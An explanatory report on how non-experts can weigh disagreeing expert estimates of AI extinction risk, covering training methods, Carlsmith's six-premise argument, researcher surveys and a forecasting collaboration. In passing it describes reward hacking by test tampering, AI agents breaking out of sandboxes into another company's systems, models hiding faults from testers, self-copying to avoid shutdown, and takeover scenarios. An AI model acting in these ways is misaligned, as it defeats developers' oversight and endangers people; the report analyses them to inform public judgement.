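# How to weigh expert opinion on AI risk when the mechanisms are technical

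## What is being judged, and why most people must rely on experts

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems more capable than today's will cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently unable to steer its own future. AI experts disagree widely on how likely this is. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award (computing's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize) for work on the technique behind today's AI, is not worried "at all" about extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Evan Hubinger leads research at the AI company Anthropic on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. He puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*).

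Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists more figures. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 to 25%. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared LeCun's prize, puts it at 10 to 20%, and Roman Yampolskiy, who studies AI safety and does not build the systems, puts it at 99.99%. Hinton says that anybody who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess", and LeCun thinks much the same.

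Voters, civil servants and people choosing a career have to form some view of AI risk, even though nearly all of them are laypeople who cannot settle the technical questions from their own knowledge. Laypeople in this sense include well-read lawyers, chemistry professors and, on some of the questions, AI researchers.

### Three outcomes that share one word

Insiders call their estimate p(doom), the probability of doom, and their estimates differ partly because they mean different things by "doom." Three outcomes need separate names. Extinction means no humans remain. Permanent disempowerment means people survive, perhaps in large numbers, but have lost control over their future for good. A mass-casualty catastrophe kills a great many people, but the survivors still govern themselves and can rebuild.

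Experts warn of different outcomes. Hubinger's figure is for the death of all humans. So is the estimate of at least 10% from Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Hubinger's colleague Samuel Marks speaks of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", a wider category, in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. According to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, sees a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which some people could survive.

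An estimate of AI risk depends on which outcome the question describes. The chance of "extinction or permanent disempowerment" cannot be lower than the chance of extinction alone, and it may be far higher, so a person can consistently give 5% to extinction and 30% to the broader outcome. The campaign group PauseAI cites a study in which the same specialists gave 3% to existential risk from AI and 12% to an AI catastrophe. Anyone who read the 3% in one newspaper and the 12% in another could mistake the fourfold difference for a disagreement between experts. A mass-casualty catastrophe also does not require losing control of AI, since a person could deliberately use an AI system to help make a biological weapon.

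Dates and conditions matter as much. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at something like a coin flip if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He hopes they will do better. One person could therefore hold both his estimate and Hubinger's "above 10%". Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* warns that the estimates it collects differ in their conditions, time horizons and definitions of doom.

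### How developers train an AI system

Much of the disagreement that remains concerns what the making of an AI system leaves inside it, so the making needs some explanation.

Mathematically, these systems are very large formulas. The formula takes text converted into numbers, combines it with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and produces a probability for each word or piece of a word that might come next. At the start the parameters are random and the output is gibberish. Developers then choose a score, which in the first stage of training measures how well the model predicts text that people have written. The model receives the opening of a passage and assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces. It then receives a penalty, called the loss, equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. A probability of 50%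 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 90% gives a loss of only 0.11.

Gradient descent is the procedure that brings the loss down. For each parameter, calculus gives a slope: how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. The training program moves the parameter a small step the other way:

new value = old value − (step size × slope)

If the slope is 2 and the step size is 0.01, the parameter falls by 0.02. The program does this for all the parameters at once, then repeats it with the next batch of text, an enormous number of times. No person picks the final values, and researchers can only partly work out from them what the system will do.

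After this stage, a model is good at continuing text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to turn it into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out long tasks with software tools. The model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a program that runs tests on code the model has written. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano helped invent, the grader is usually a second model, trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer they would prefer.

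No one types in an aim at any point in this process. Developers write down how they want a system to behave, sometimes at length, and give it instructions when it runs, but whether the system follows an instruction is a result of training. Gamereactor's *Artificial Intelligence "could kill us all by the end of the decade"* quotes Marks as saying that developers "cannot program" AI to behave as they want. Suppose a coding task earns a full score when every test passes. A model can repair the faulty program, or it can tamper with the tests. If the grader checks only the test results, both attempts earn the same score, and training strengthens whichever one the model happened to produce. Researchers call the tampering reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend.

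So a claim about how AI could endanger people is partly a claim about what this procedure produces. For example, experts disagree about why AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. Christiano thinks that current training yields models that want high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and that the attack unfolded almost as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not aim to take over. LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the fault lay in leaky sandboxes, the sealed-off computing environments meant to hold them. According to *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026), security specialists also saw the incidents so far as grounds for tighter oversight, not panic.

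These people may well agree on most of what happened. A security engineer can judge whether the sandbox was badly built. But whether a much more capable model, trained the same way, would do something worse depends on which of several equally high-scoring ways of behaving the learning algorithm tends to produce (its inductive bias), and on whether good behaviour in tests could serve other aims (scheming).

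### Why a famous name settles little

In this report, an expert is someone who knows much more than a layperson about a stated question and can use that knowledge on new cases. Both parts of this definition come from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's paper *Experts* (2001), which shaped much of the later discussion. The words "about a stated question" matter most here, because expertise always belongs to a particular domain, which Grundmann's *Experts* lists as an uncontroversial fact. Grundmann adds that a reputation for expertise is neither necessary nor sufficient for having it, since there are unrecognised geniuses and charlatans.

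Grundmann also uses an example to show that access to good answers does not make someone an expert. Max knows no higher mathematics, but his close friend is a world-famous mathematician who answers any question at once. Max can therefore give true answers to almost any mathematical question, but he is not a mathematician because he cannot reason from the evidence himself. A commentator who reliably passes on what one laboratory's researchers think is in the same position. Such reports can be useful, but they add nothing to what the researchers already said.

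LeCun, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, but Hinton and Bengio are now deeply concerned about the risks of AI and LeCun is not. A layperson who wants to defer to a Turing laureate therefore has to choose which one. The award is good evidence that all three understood how to make neural networks learn, which is relevant, but not that any of them can foresee what a future system will do after a kind of training they never ran, let alone how governments would respond.

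### Relying on other people's reasons

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that studying the evidence oneself is unworkable on almost every subject, and that trying to do it across the board makes a person's beliefs worse. His main example is a 99-author physics paper from 1983 on short-lived particles. The team spent about 50 person-years building and improving the equipment and perhaps another 50 collecting the data, then searched two and a half million pictures and found 47 usable events. Many of the 99 could not have explained how a given number in the paper was obtained. None of them could have done the experiment alone, and the experimenters were not competent to revise the theory that their results might upset.

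He concludes that a person can have good reason to believe something without having the evidence for it, if they have good reason to think someone else has it. Scientists routinely rely on each other in this way, because a specialist in one field is often a layperson in a neighboring one. In AI, for example, a researcher who designs training runs will normally take biologists' word on how hard it is to make a pathogen.

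Hardwig recommends deference, which means adopting an expert's opinion because the expert holds it, not because one has judged the reasons. On his account, a layperson may raise objections but must let the expert decide whether they are any good. Grundmann has a similarly strict definition of deference, as accepting an authority's judgements in a domain whatever other reasons one has. He notes that the philosopher Jennifer Lackey disagrees. She sees experts as advisers, whose word carries great weight but does not override everything else a person knows.

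Separating two credences, or probabilities for a claim, helps a person track how much they are deferring. Their own impression is the credence they would have from the arguments alone, before allowing for what anyone else thinks. Their considered view is their credence after making that allowance. For example, someone might read the arguments that AI will cause human extinction and form an own impression of about 30%, then learn that most people who know the subject better say less than 5%, and settle on a considered view of 8%. Under full deference, their own impression would have no effect on their considered view.

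Experts also have both numbers, and rarely say which one they are giving. Hinton may be an example. In 2024 he put his personal estimate of the existential threat at "more than 50 percent", according to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page of quotations on the advocacy website If Anyone Builds It. The 10 to 20% in Axios is much lower. The higher figure could be his own impression, and the lower one could take into account colleagues who worry less. He may also have changed his mind, or meant something different by the threat.

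### Two experts who contradict each other

Hardwig's advice works when the experts broadly agree. When they are divided, he grants that the layperson has no method for choosing except to rank the experts and follow the best, who may also disagree. If they do, the layperson must suspend belief or, if that is impossible, arrive at a belief on some admittedly non-rational basis. This would leave laypeople with little guidance on AI risk.

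Goldman takes up the problem at this point. His layperson faces two rival experts and has no opinion on the subject that could serve to judge between them. Goldman's reply to Hardwig is that such a person may still find reasons to think that one expert has better reasons than the other, much as a juror who never saw the crime can find out which witness was standing close enough to see it. He names five places to look, and each can let the layperson down:

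1. The arguments the experts offer. A layperson often cannot check the technical premises, but can notice that one side answers every objection while the other leaves them standing. Polish and coaching can look just like mastery.
2. The agreement of other experts. A hundred people who took their opinion from one teacher add nothing to the teacher's word.
3. Credentials and other appraisals by fellow experts. These are worth no more than the judgement of whoever hands them out, and a whole profession can certify its members in a skill it does not have.
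4. Interests and biases. Goldman cites a study of research on cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions and only 5% of those that drug companies paid for. The check fails when both rivals have something to gain, or when their whole field leans the same way.
5. Track record. This may be the layperson's best evidence, Goldman thinks, because a claim that only specialists can assess today may become plain to everyone later, as with a predicted eclipse. But laypeople can seldom get hold of the record, and nobody has one for human extinction.

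He calls his own conclusion "decidedly mixed", and AI risk is a harder case than most of those he considers. In his strong sense, an expert must already know many truths about the field's main question. In a weaker sense, an expert need only know the evidence and what the leading researchers make of it. Plenty of people are experts on AI extinction in the weaker sense. It is doubtful that anyone has shown themselves to be one in the strong sense, given that CBS News reports OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writing that it is becoming "increasingly difficult to understand exactly how capable" AI is.

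Strong expertise is easier to find on smaller questions, such as how models behave under a given kind of training or how well a sandbox contains them. A layperson therefore does best to start by splitting the risk question into parts and finding out who knows about each. The next step is to look at surveys of experts, then at the experts' track records, their interests, and how independently they formed their opinions. After that, it helps to follow one disputed technical argument closely and decide how much weight to give one's own reading of it. The last steps are to combine the estimates and choose what to do while the experts still disagree.

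## Splitting the risk question and matching each part to the right experts

The question "how likely is an AI catastrophe?" has at least five parts, and hardly anyone knows much about all of them:

1. Capability: will anyone build AI systems that plan well and outdo people at the kinds of work that bring power, and when?
2. Aims: what will training leave those systems trying to do?
3. Correction: if some of their aims are faulty, will developers notice and repair them in time?
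4. Harm: what could a faulty system do to people who were trying to stop it?
5. Response: how will companies, governments and the public behave once things start going wrong?

Each part is about what happens if the earlier ones went badly. What a faulty system could do matters only if faulty systems exist and their developers have failed to catch them. The probability of each part, given the earlier ones, is called a conditional probability, and multiplying these gives the chance that everything on the list happens. The list covers misalignment, where a system pursues aims its developers did not intend. If a person deliberately uses AI to make a weapon, the second part doesn't apply, because the person supplies the aim.

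### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, put numbers on a list like this while working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI risk research. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the chance that by 2070 AI systems would seek power in ways nobody intended and permanently disempower humanity. The argument has six premises, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true.

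| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Chance that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand what power over people would gain them, and beat the best humans at work such as science, strategy or persuasion | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive enough to release | 40% | 20.8% |
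| 4. Some released systems do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives reasons for each number. The 65% came from his own forecast of AI progress, which relied on his colleagues' investigations and on expert opinion, and he invites readers with other forecasts to substitute their own numbers. He held back 20% on the second premise because collections of narrow, specialised programs might handle most tasks. He was torn on the third. Training finds systems that score well but doesn't give developers direct control over the systems' aims, so some aims could be faulty. But testing should expose many faults, and a system would hide its faults to get released only under a rather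 particular pattern of incentives. On the fifth, he thought the world might well respond effectively once the damage reached a trillion dollars, which is about six Hurricane Katrinas.

The breakdown lets a reader find the number a conclusion depends on. Someone who now takes the first two premises as certain and keeps Carlsmith's other four figures gets 9.9%. Someone who doubles the third and fifth figures and keeps the rest gets about 21%. Their answers differ by a factor of two, and the breakdown shows that they disagree about how hard it is to build safe systems and whether a disaster would spread, as well as about the development of AI.

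Carlsmith's 5% estimate is now out of date. He warned at the time that his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and that pessimistic inputs raised it to around 40%. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. In November 2025, as he left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, he wrote that the technology such companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's future. He gave no date for that, so it can't be directly compared with his figure for 2070.

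### Do long chains of premises understate the risk?

Nate Soares then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose leading figures are among the most pessimistic people in the field. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argues that 5% is much too low and that the method is part of the reason. People who want to seem reasonably uncertain tend to give a probability near 50% at every step, which produces about 1.6% over six steps and 12.5% over three, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two, and Soares suspects that it mostly reflects the number of steps.

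The underlying worry is about hidden common causes. Suppose that three things must go wrong for a disaster, that each has an even chance, and that all three depend on whether AI developers are careless. If they are careless, which is also an even chance, each thing goes wrong 90% of the time. If they are careful, each goes wrong 10% of the time. Multiplying 50% by itself three times gives 12.5%, but the true chance of disaster is

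½ × 0.9³ + ½ × 0.1³ = 36.5%

Someone who conditions properly recognizes that if the first thing goes wrong, the developers are probably careless. That person therefore raises the second probability to 82% and the third to 89%, which gives the correct product. Soares doubts that many people raise the later probabilities far enough.

He also shows how the same habit could produce an alarming answer. Suppose survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Multiplying modest-sounding probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% then gives humanity a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith replied that this works only if survival needs all three, which is doubtful, since people might survive with less time or a less competent research culture.

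His broader reply is that some claims do need many things to happen, and that squeezing them into one or two premises hides this. For example, a forecast that someone will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning during a shark attack should give each event its own probability. He also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The match is only weakly reassuring, because he was trying to keep his numbers consistent and admits that he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. He conceded to Soares that the overlap between worlds where AI does a trillion dollars of damage and worlds where it takes over may be larger than his 40% allowed.

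Eli Lifland, a forecaster, criticizes the framing for a different reason in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Carlsmith asks whether humanity avoids a catastrophe, but Lifland would ask whether it reaches a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. A world that reached 2070 without a catastrophe, but with the danger still growing, would count as a success only on Carlsmith's question.

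Soares, a pessimist who criticizes long chains of premises, ran quickly through all six of Carlsmith's premises and gave them 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. His own three-premise estimate was 77%. Since the two methods gave him similar results, most of the distance between him and Carlsmith must come from how likely they think the premises are. They differ most on whether safe systems are much harder to build (90% for Soares, 40% for Carlsmith) and whether the damage would spread to everyone (95% for Soares, 40% for Carlsmith).

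Carlsmith had predicted something like this. In the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he doubted that people whose overall estimates were far from his would accept his individual numbers and object only to multiplying them. A layperson can check for the effect by guessing the whole risk directly, then multiplying the probabilities of the steps, and asking why the two answers differ, without assuming that either is better.

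### Whose knowledge bears on which part

Machine-learning researchers' expertise is most clearly relevant to the question of capability. They know what current methods can do and which problems those methods have failed to solve. Staff at the leading laboratories can be months ahead of outsiders because they work with models that outsiders have not seen. Carlsmith gave closer contact with the reality of AI development as one of his reasons for joining Anthropic. He also listed confidential information, a possible echo chamber, and the need for company approval to publish about his own work there as drawbacks. (Shares and salaries are a separate problem, covered in the discussion of interests.) Because of these restrictions on sharing information, outsiders hear only some of what laboratory staff know. Even if they heard all of it, they would learn mostly about the next few models, and much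 less about those that might exist in 2050.

The question of what aims training produces is narrower than the question of how to make training work. The relevant experts are researchers who study how learning algorithms behave in situations that training did not cover, and alignment researchers, who study unintended aims. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides the question further into three claims: that systems will form aims that conflict with human ones, that they will seek power to achieve those aims, and that they will know whether they are in training or in use. The division helps because experimenters can test today's models for the last of these but cannot yet test for a successful grab at power.

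The question of correction needs both alignment researchers, who design the tests, and the laboratory staff who run them and know what happens when a test gives a bad result shortly before a launch. Carlsmith expected ordinary testing to catch many problems unless a system was actively deceiving its testers. He also noted that a system with long-term aims might have reason to behave well for years after release, until misbehaving became worth the risk. The question needs security engineers too, because containing a system that is trying to get out resembles their usual work of keeping intruders out.

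Most AI researchers are laypeople on the question of harm. Soares imagines a system that designs microscopic machines, hires people over the internet to carry out the laboratory steps, and kills everyone at once when the machines have spread through the world's population. He thinks the only real obstacle is the quality of the thinking. Carlsmith answered that stories of AI takeover get harder to tell without advanced biotechnology, nanotechnology and nearly unlimited hacking, and he notes in his original report that some science needs laboratories, workers and slow physical experiments. A molecular biologist knows far more than either man about how often a design that looks right on paper fails in the lab. A network security specialist knows how much of the world's infrastructure one intruder could reach. But these experts mostly know what is hard for people, and whether it would be as hard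 for a much more capable system depends on the answer to the question about capability.

The fifth part belongs to historians, political scientists and others who study how institutions react to danger. Carlsmith takes some comfort from the fact that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power, and that countries have largely kept away from human cloning. Soares points to COVID-19, which he calls a 10 trillion dollar warning, and predicts that governments will not even manage to ban the riskiest virus research afterwards. Carlsmith finds this example fairly compelling, but thinks a failed AI attack that killed 50 million people would bring research bans and perhaps threats of war against any country that continued the research. Soares agrees that such an attack might change minds but doesn't expect one, because an AI able to kill 50 million people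 could probably kill everyone.

Neither man studies governments for a living, and their technical knowledge doesn't make them experts on how a frightened public would behave. Yet a good part of the difference between 5% and 77% depends on that behavior.

Forecasters don't match any single part of the risk question. Their skill is in assigning probabilities to events and noticing common errors. One forecaster, commenting on Carlsmith's draft, wrote that breaking a question into steps is a standard tool in geopolitical forecasting, because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events. The longest chain he could remember using had four steps. We have to judge from forecasters' track record whether their skill carries over to questions about 2070.

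### Is every machine-learning researcher an expert on AI risk?

News reports often present "AI experts" as a single group. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, checked whether people in that group know the arguments about risk. He emailed a questionnaire to 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, along with about 100 doctoral students. He also included some of his professional contacts and researchers from a Cambridge safety fellowship that he belonged to and that funded the study. The 111 people who responded had all taken graduate courses in machine learning or worked in it for at least a year, which is a low standard for expertise. About two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety.

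Field asked how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety. The safety terms were:

- the alignment problem itself;
- scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors;
- instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to want the same means, such as staying in operation;
- coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed.

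A third of the sample had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard the name. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight, 63% for instrumental convergence, and 77% for coherent extrapolated volition. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. (Field's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all.) Instrumental convergence is close to the centre of Carlsmith's argument because it is the reason to expect systems with ordinary aims to seek power. Most of this sample would have struggled to explain a main premise of the argument that reporters might ask them to judge.

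Still, a test of vocabulary can mislead. About 40% of the same people barely knew two of the machine-learning terms, empirical risk minimisation and Markov random fields, but they may be competent in areas of machine learning that don't require those terms. And 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge by themselves in sufficiently advanced AI, which is much the same idea as instrumental convergence. Some of them had evidently thought of the idea, or picked it up, without knowing the term.

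People who knew the terms did tend to be more concerned. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Of those who knew instrumental convergence, 29% thought that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the others. People more familiar with instrumental convergence also tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, with a correlation of −0.23 (on a scale from −1 to 1). Squaring that gives the share of the variation in one that goes along with the other, about 5%. Familiarity is therefore of very little use in predicting what any one researcher thinks, although Field describes the link as strong in his conclusion.

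The safety researchers may also account for much of the link, since they both know the terms and worry more. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated 1.57 on average, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. The comparison included very few safety researchers, probably seven, since every average Field gives for them is a multiple of one-seventh.

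Field found that opinions fell into two groups. In the first, AI is a controllable tool. People who think that AIs will have no goals of their own also tend to think that the risks are overstated and that an off switch will be enough, and they want advanced AI sooner. In the second, AI is an agent that people may fail to control. People with this view tend to expect drives towards self-preservation and want researchers to worry about catastrophe. These are tendencies across the sample, and many people fit neither group. While 43% said that catastrophic risks are overstated, 77% said that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so a fair number must have said both. The two answers are consistent, since a person can think that newspapers exaggerate a danger and still want engineers to work on it.

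All this weakens the case for treating every machine-learning researcher as an expert on AI risk. Field quotes Roman Yampolskiy's comparison with software developers, who are not cybersecurity experts just because they write software. But the survey doesn't establish safety researchers as the experts either, since they were slightly less familiar with the machine-learning terms, especially the harder ones. Knowing a literature also makes someone an expert only in the weaker of Goldman's two senses, because a person can know every term in a field whose main claims are false.

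### Does knowledge raise concern, or does concern lead people to study?

Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research. If he is right, the opinions of people who have studied the arguments should count for more, and those people are more worried.

The same figures could also arise if people who are already worried read about the subject and some of them make it their career. Carlsmith says that the people with whom he discussed AI risk most, himself included, were "*heavily* selected for being concerned". One reader of his draft illustrated the effect with an example. Suppose that the available evidence supports a credence of 5%, and that researchers' own impressions scatter around 5% by luck. Those who land on 20% are more likely to go into safety research, so a poll of safety researchers would find about 20%, even though they had no information that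 anyone else lacked. In that case, a layperson should adjust the researchers' figure downward.

The same reader saw that selection can also work the other way. Some people may recognise a danger sooner than others. If the danger is real, they will enter the field early, and their high estimates will be more accurate than other people's. So we can't tell from self-selection alone how far to adjust safety researchers' estimates, or even in which direction. Sceptics select themselves too, since people who think the subject is nonsense rarely spend years on it. As a result, few people know the arguments thoroughly and reject them, and those few are unusually valuable to listen to.

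An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would recruit machine-learning students who have no settled opinion and randomly assign half to a term-long course on alignment that includes the best sceptical replies. The others would take an equally long course on something else. All the students would report their credence in the risk before the course, after it, and a year later. If knowledge raises concern, the alignment students should end up more worried than the others. If worried people seek out the knowledge, the two groups should end up about equally worried, and the students who later choose safety careers should have been more worried than the rest at the start.

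Field ran a small experiment of this kind. He randomly gave each participant one of four short readings: a passage on alignment by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook; two other warnings about technology; and a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions barely changed, and he could not show that the warnings had more effect than the magazine article. But the reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey. Few people revise their view of the future after reading a single passage, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of proper study.

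### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict events, ran what it called an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned. The sceptics were two specialists and nine superforecasters, who are chosen for a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts and usually have no special knowledge of the subject. The concerned participants were all specialists. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended them. For eight weeks both groups read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

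At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. The concerned group's median was still more than 150 times the sceptics', and many participants said the arguments had not caused the changes.

This is hard to attribute to ignorance. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, and after 80 hours the sceptics knew much more about AI risk than most of the researchers in Field's survey probably do. So at least some people can learn the case for worry and stay unconvinced. But we can't tell from the study how typical machine-learning researchers would respond, because FRI chose people who disagreed strongly. Nearly all the sceptics were forecasters and all the worried participants were specialists, so their differences of opinion are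 hard to separate from differences in training, temperament and social circle.

FRI also asked the participants to look for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their conclusions, and wanted ones that would be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could, for example, copy itself and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who put little trust in theory but said they would respond to real demonstrations, while the concerned group would be reassured if years of progress passed without one. Even so, FRI expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the median pair, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7.

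Otherwise the two groups' best questions differed, with the concerned participants' being about alignment research and the sceptics' about lethal technologies and AI systems that demonstrably seek power. Near-term economic effects, though widely discussed in public, hardly mattered to either group. One of the more informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds, which suggests that some participants were deferring to one another.

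Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields (the median probabilities were 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned). They disagreed about how long it would then take for AI to far surpass humans at everything that matters, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements are again about capability, aims, harm and response, and only the first two are mainly questions about machine learning.

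Much of the gap also closed when FRI instead asked for the chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, by causing a major fall in population, very low well-being or extinction. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. This question had a longer horizon and covered a wider range of outcomes, so we can't tell from the medians which change brought the groups together. Timing clearly played a part, since the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

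The remaining dispute was largely about where to start. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from the fact that less intelligent species have often died out when a more intelligent one arrived, as large mammals did on most continents when humans turned up. Each side had a historical precedent and thought the other had to explain why it did not apply.

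Readers of FRI's summary discussed this burden of proof. One suggested that the worried side relies on long arguments because it must explain how a break with the past will come about, whereas the other side can point out that it has never happened. Another accepted this explanation but wrote that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that having to use one does not make it more reliable. He added that such an argument's failure to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records is strong evidence against it. The strength of that evidence depends on how well accuracy on questions that resolve within a year or two predicts accuracy on a question about 2100.

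### What Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Mitchell dispute

Splitting the question this way makes it easier to see what some of the best-known researchers disagree about. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among 25 authors who warned in the journal *Science* in 2024 that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems. Hinton's argument is mostly about aims, and relies on an idea called instrumental convergence. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that any sufficiently smart agent will soon develop the goals of staying alive and gaining more control, because both help with almost any task. He rejects the idea that people could keep such systems submissive, and suggests trying to give them something like a mother's concern for her child.

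Bengio puts more weight on the decision to build agents. In 2025 he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop what he calls Scientist AI, which would explain and predict things without pursuing goals in the world. If that works, society could have much of the benefit of capable AI without agents that have reasons to resist control. He disputes the claim that developers have no choice but to build agents, which corresponds to Carlsmith's second premise. His critics can reply that companies will build them anyway as long as customers pay for them.

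Yann LeCun rejects the argument for two reasons. He has long held that the language models behind today's chatbots will not lead to human-level intelligence, and therefore that companies are not building the systems people fear. He also denies that intelligence brings a wish to dominate, and says engineers can give future systems explicit objectives and guardrails that they cannot get around. If agents built on language models do become very capable, the first claim is wrong, and the second gives no reason to think those agents are safe, because it is about machines with a different design. LeCun's technical knowledge plainly bears on the first claim, which is a forecast about capability, but other people with comparable knowledge disagree with him.

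Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, joined LeCun against Bengio in a public debate on existential risk in Toronto in 2023. She objects to the concept of superintelligence that the argument for existential risk relies on. In a 2019 newspaper essay and a 2021 paper, *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*, she questioned whether a machine could be brilliant at every task and yet pursue some goal rigidly, with no common sense about what people meant by it. She argues that human intelligence is bound up with emotions, culture and a body, and that nothing in psychology suggests pure reasoning power can be separated from them. Carlsmith replies to this kind of view that a program built to lose at chess does not start trying to win as it gets smarter. He holds that understanding what people want is separate from wanting it. Whether a machine that learned from human writing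 could have the first without the second is partly a question for cognitive scientists such as Mitchell, whom a list of machine-learning researchers could easily leave out.

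## Reading surveys of expert opinion

Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Mitchell each give only their own opinion, and their fame doesn't show how many of their colleagues agree with them. The best-known attempt to find out is a survey of AI researchers that Katja Grace has led four times since 2016. She explains her methods in the *FAQ* on the blog of AI Impacts, the Berkeley research group that runs the survey.

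Her team collected answers for the latest round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the team asked how likely it is that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10%.

Aaron Scher of MIRI shortened this in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), giving the researchers' median view as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". His version leaves out disempowerment, which may account for much of the 10%. Grace says one of the survey's main weaknesses is that she can't tell how much of their probability respondents put on literal extinction. She sees some evidence that the share is small, because several respondents mentioned other disasters in their written comments.

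### Medians, means and quartiles

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are ordered from lowest to highest. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by how many there are, so a few very high answers pull it up. For the same question in the same round, the mean was 18.3%. If five people answered 1%, 1%, 10%, 25% and 53%, the median would be 10% and the mean would be 18%. If the last person had answered 98% instead, the mean would be 27% and the median would still be 10%.

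Reporters sometimes confuse the median with the mean. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered this question in the 2023 round, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* called the 5% the mean. Anyone who compared that figure with the actual mean for 2024 would think researchers' estimates had more than tripled in 14 months, but the mean rose by about two percentage points.

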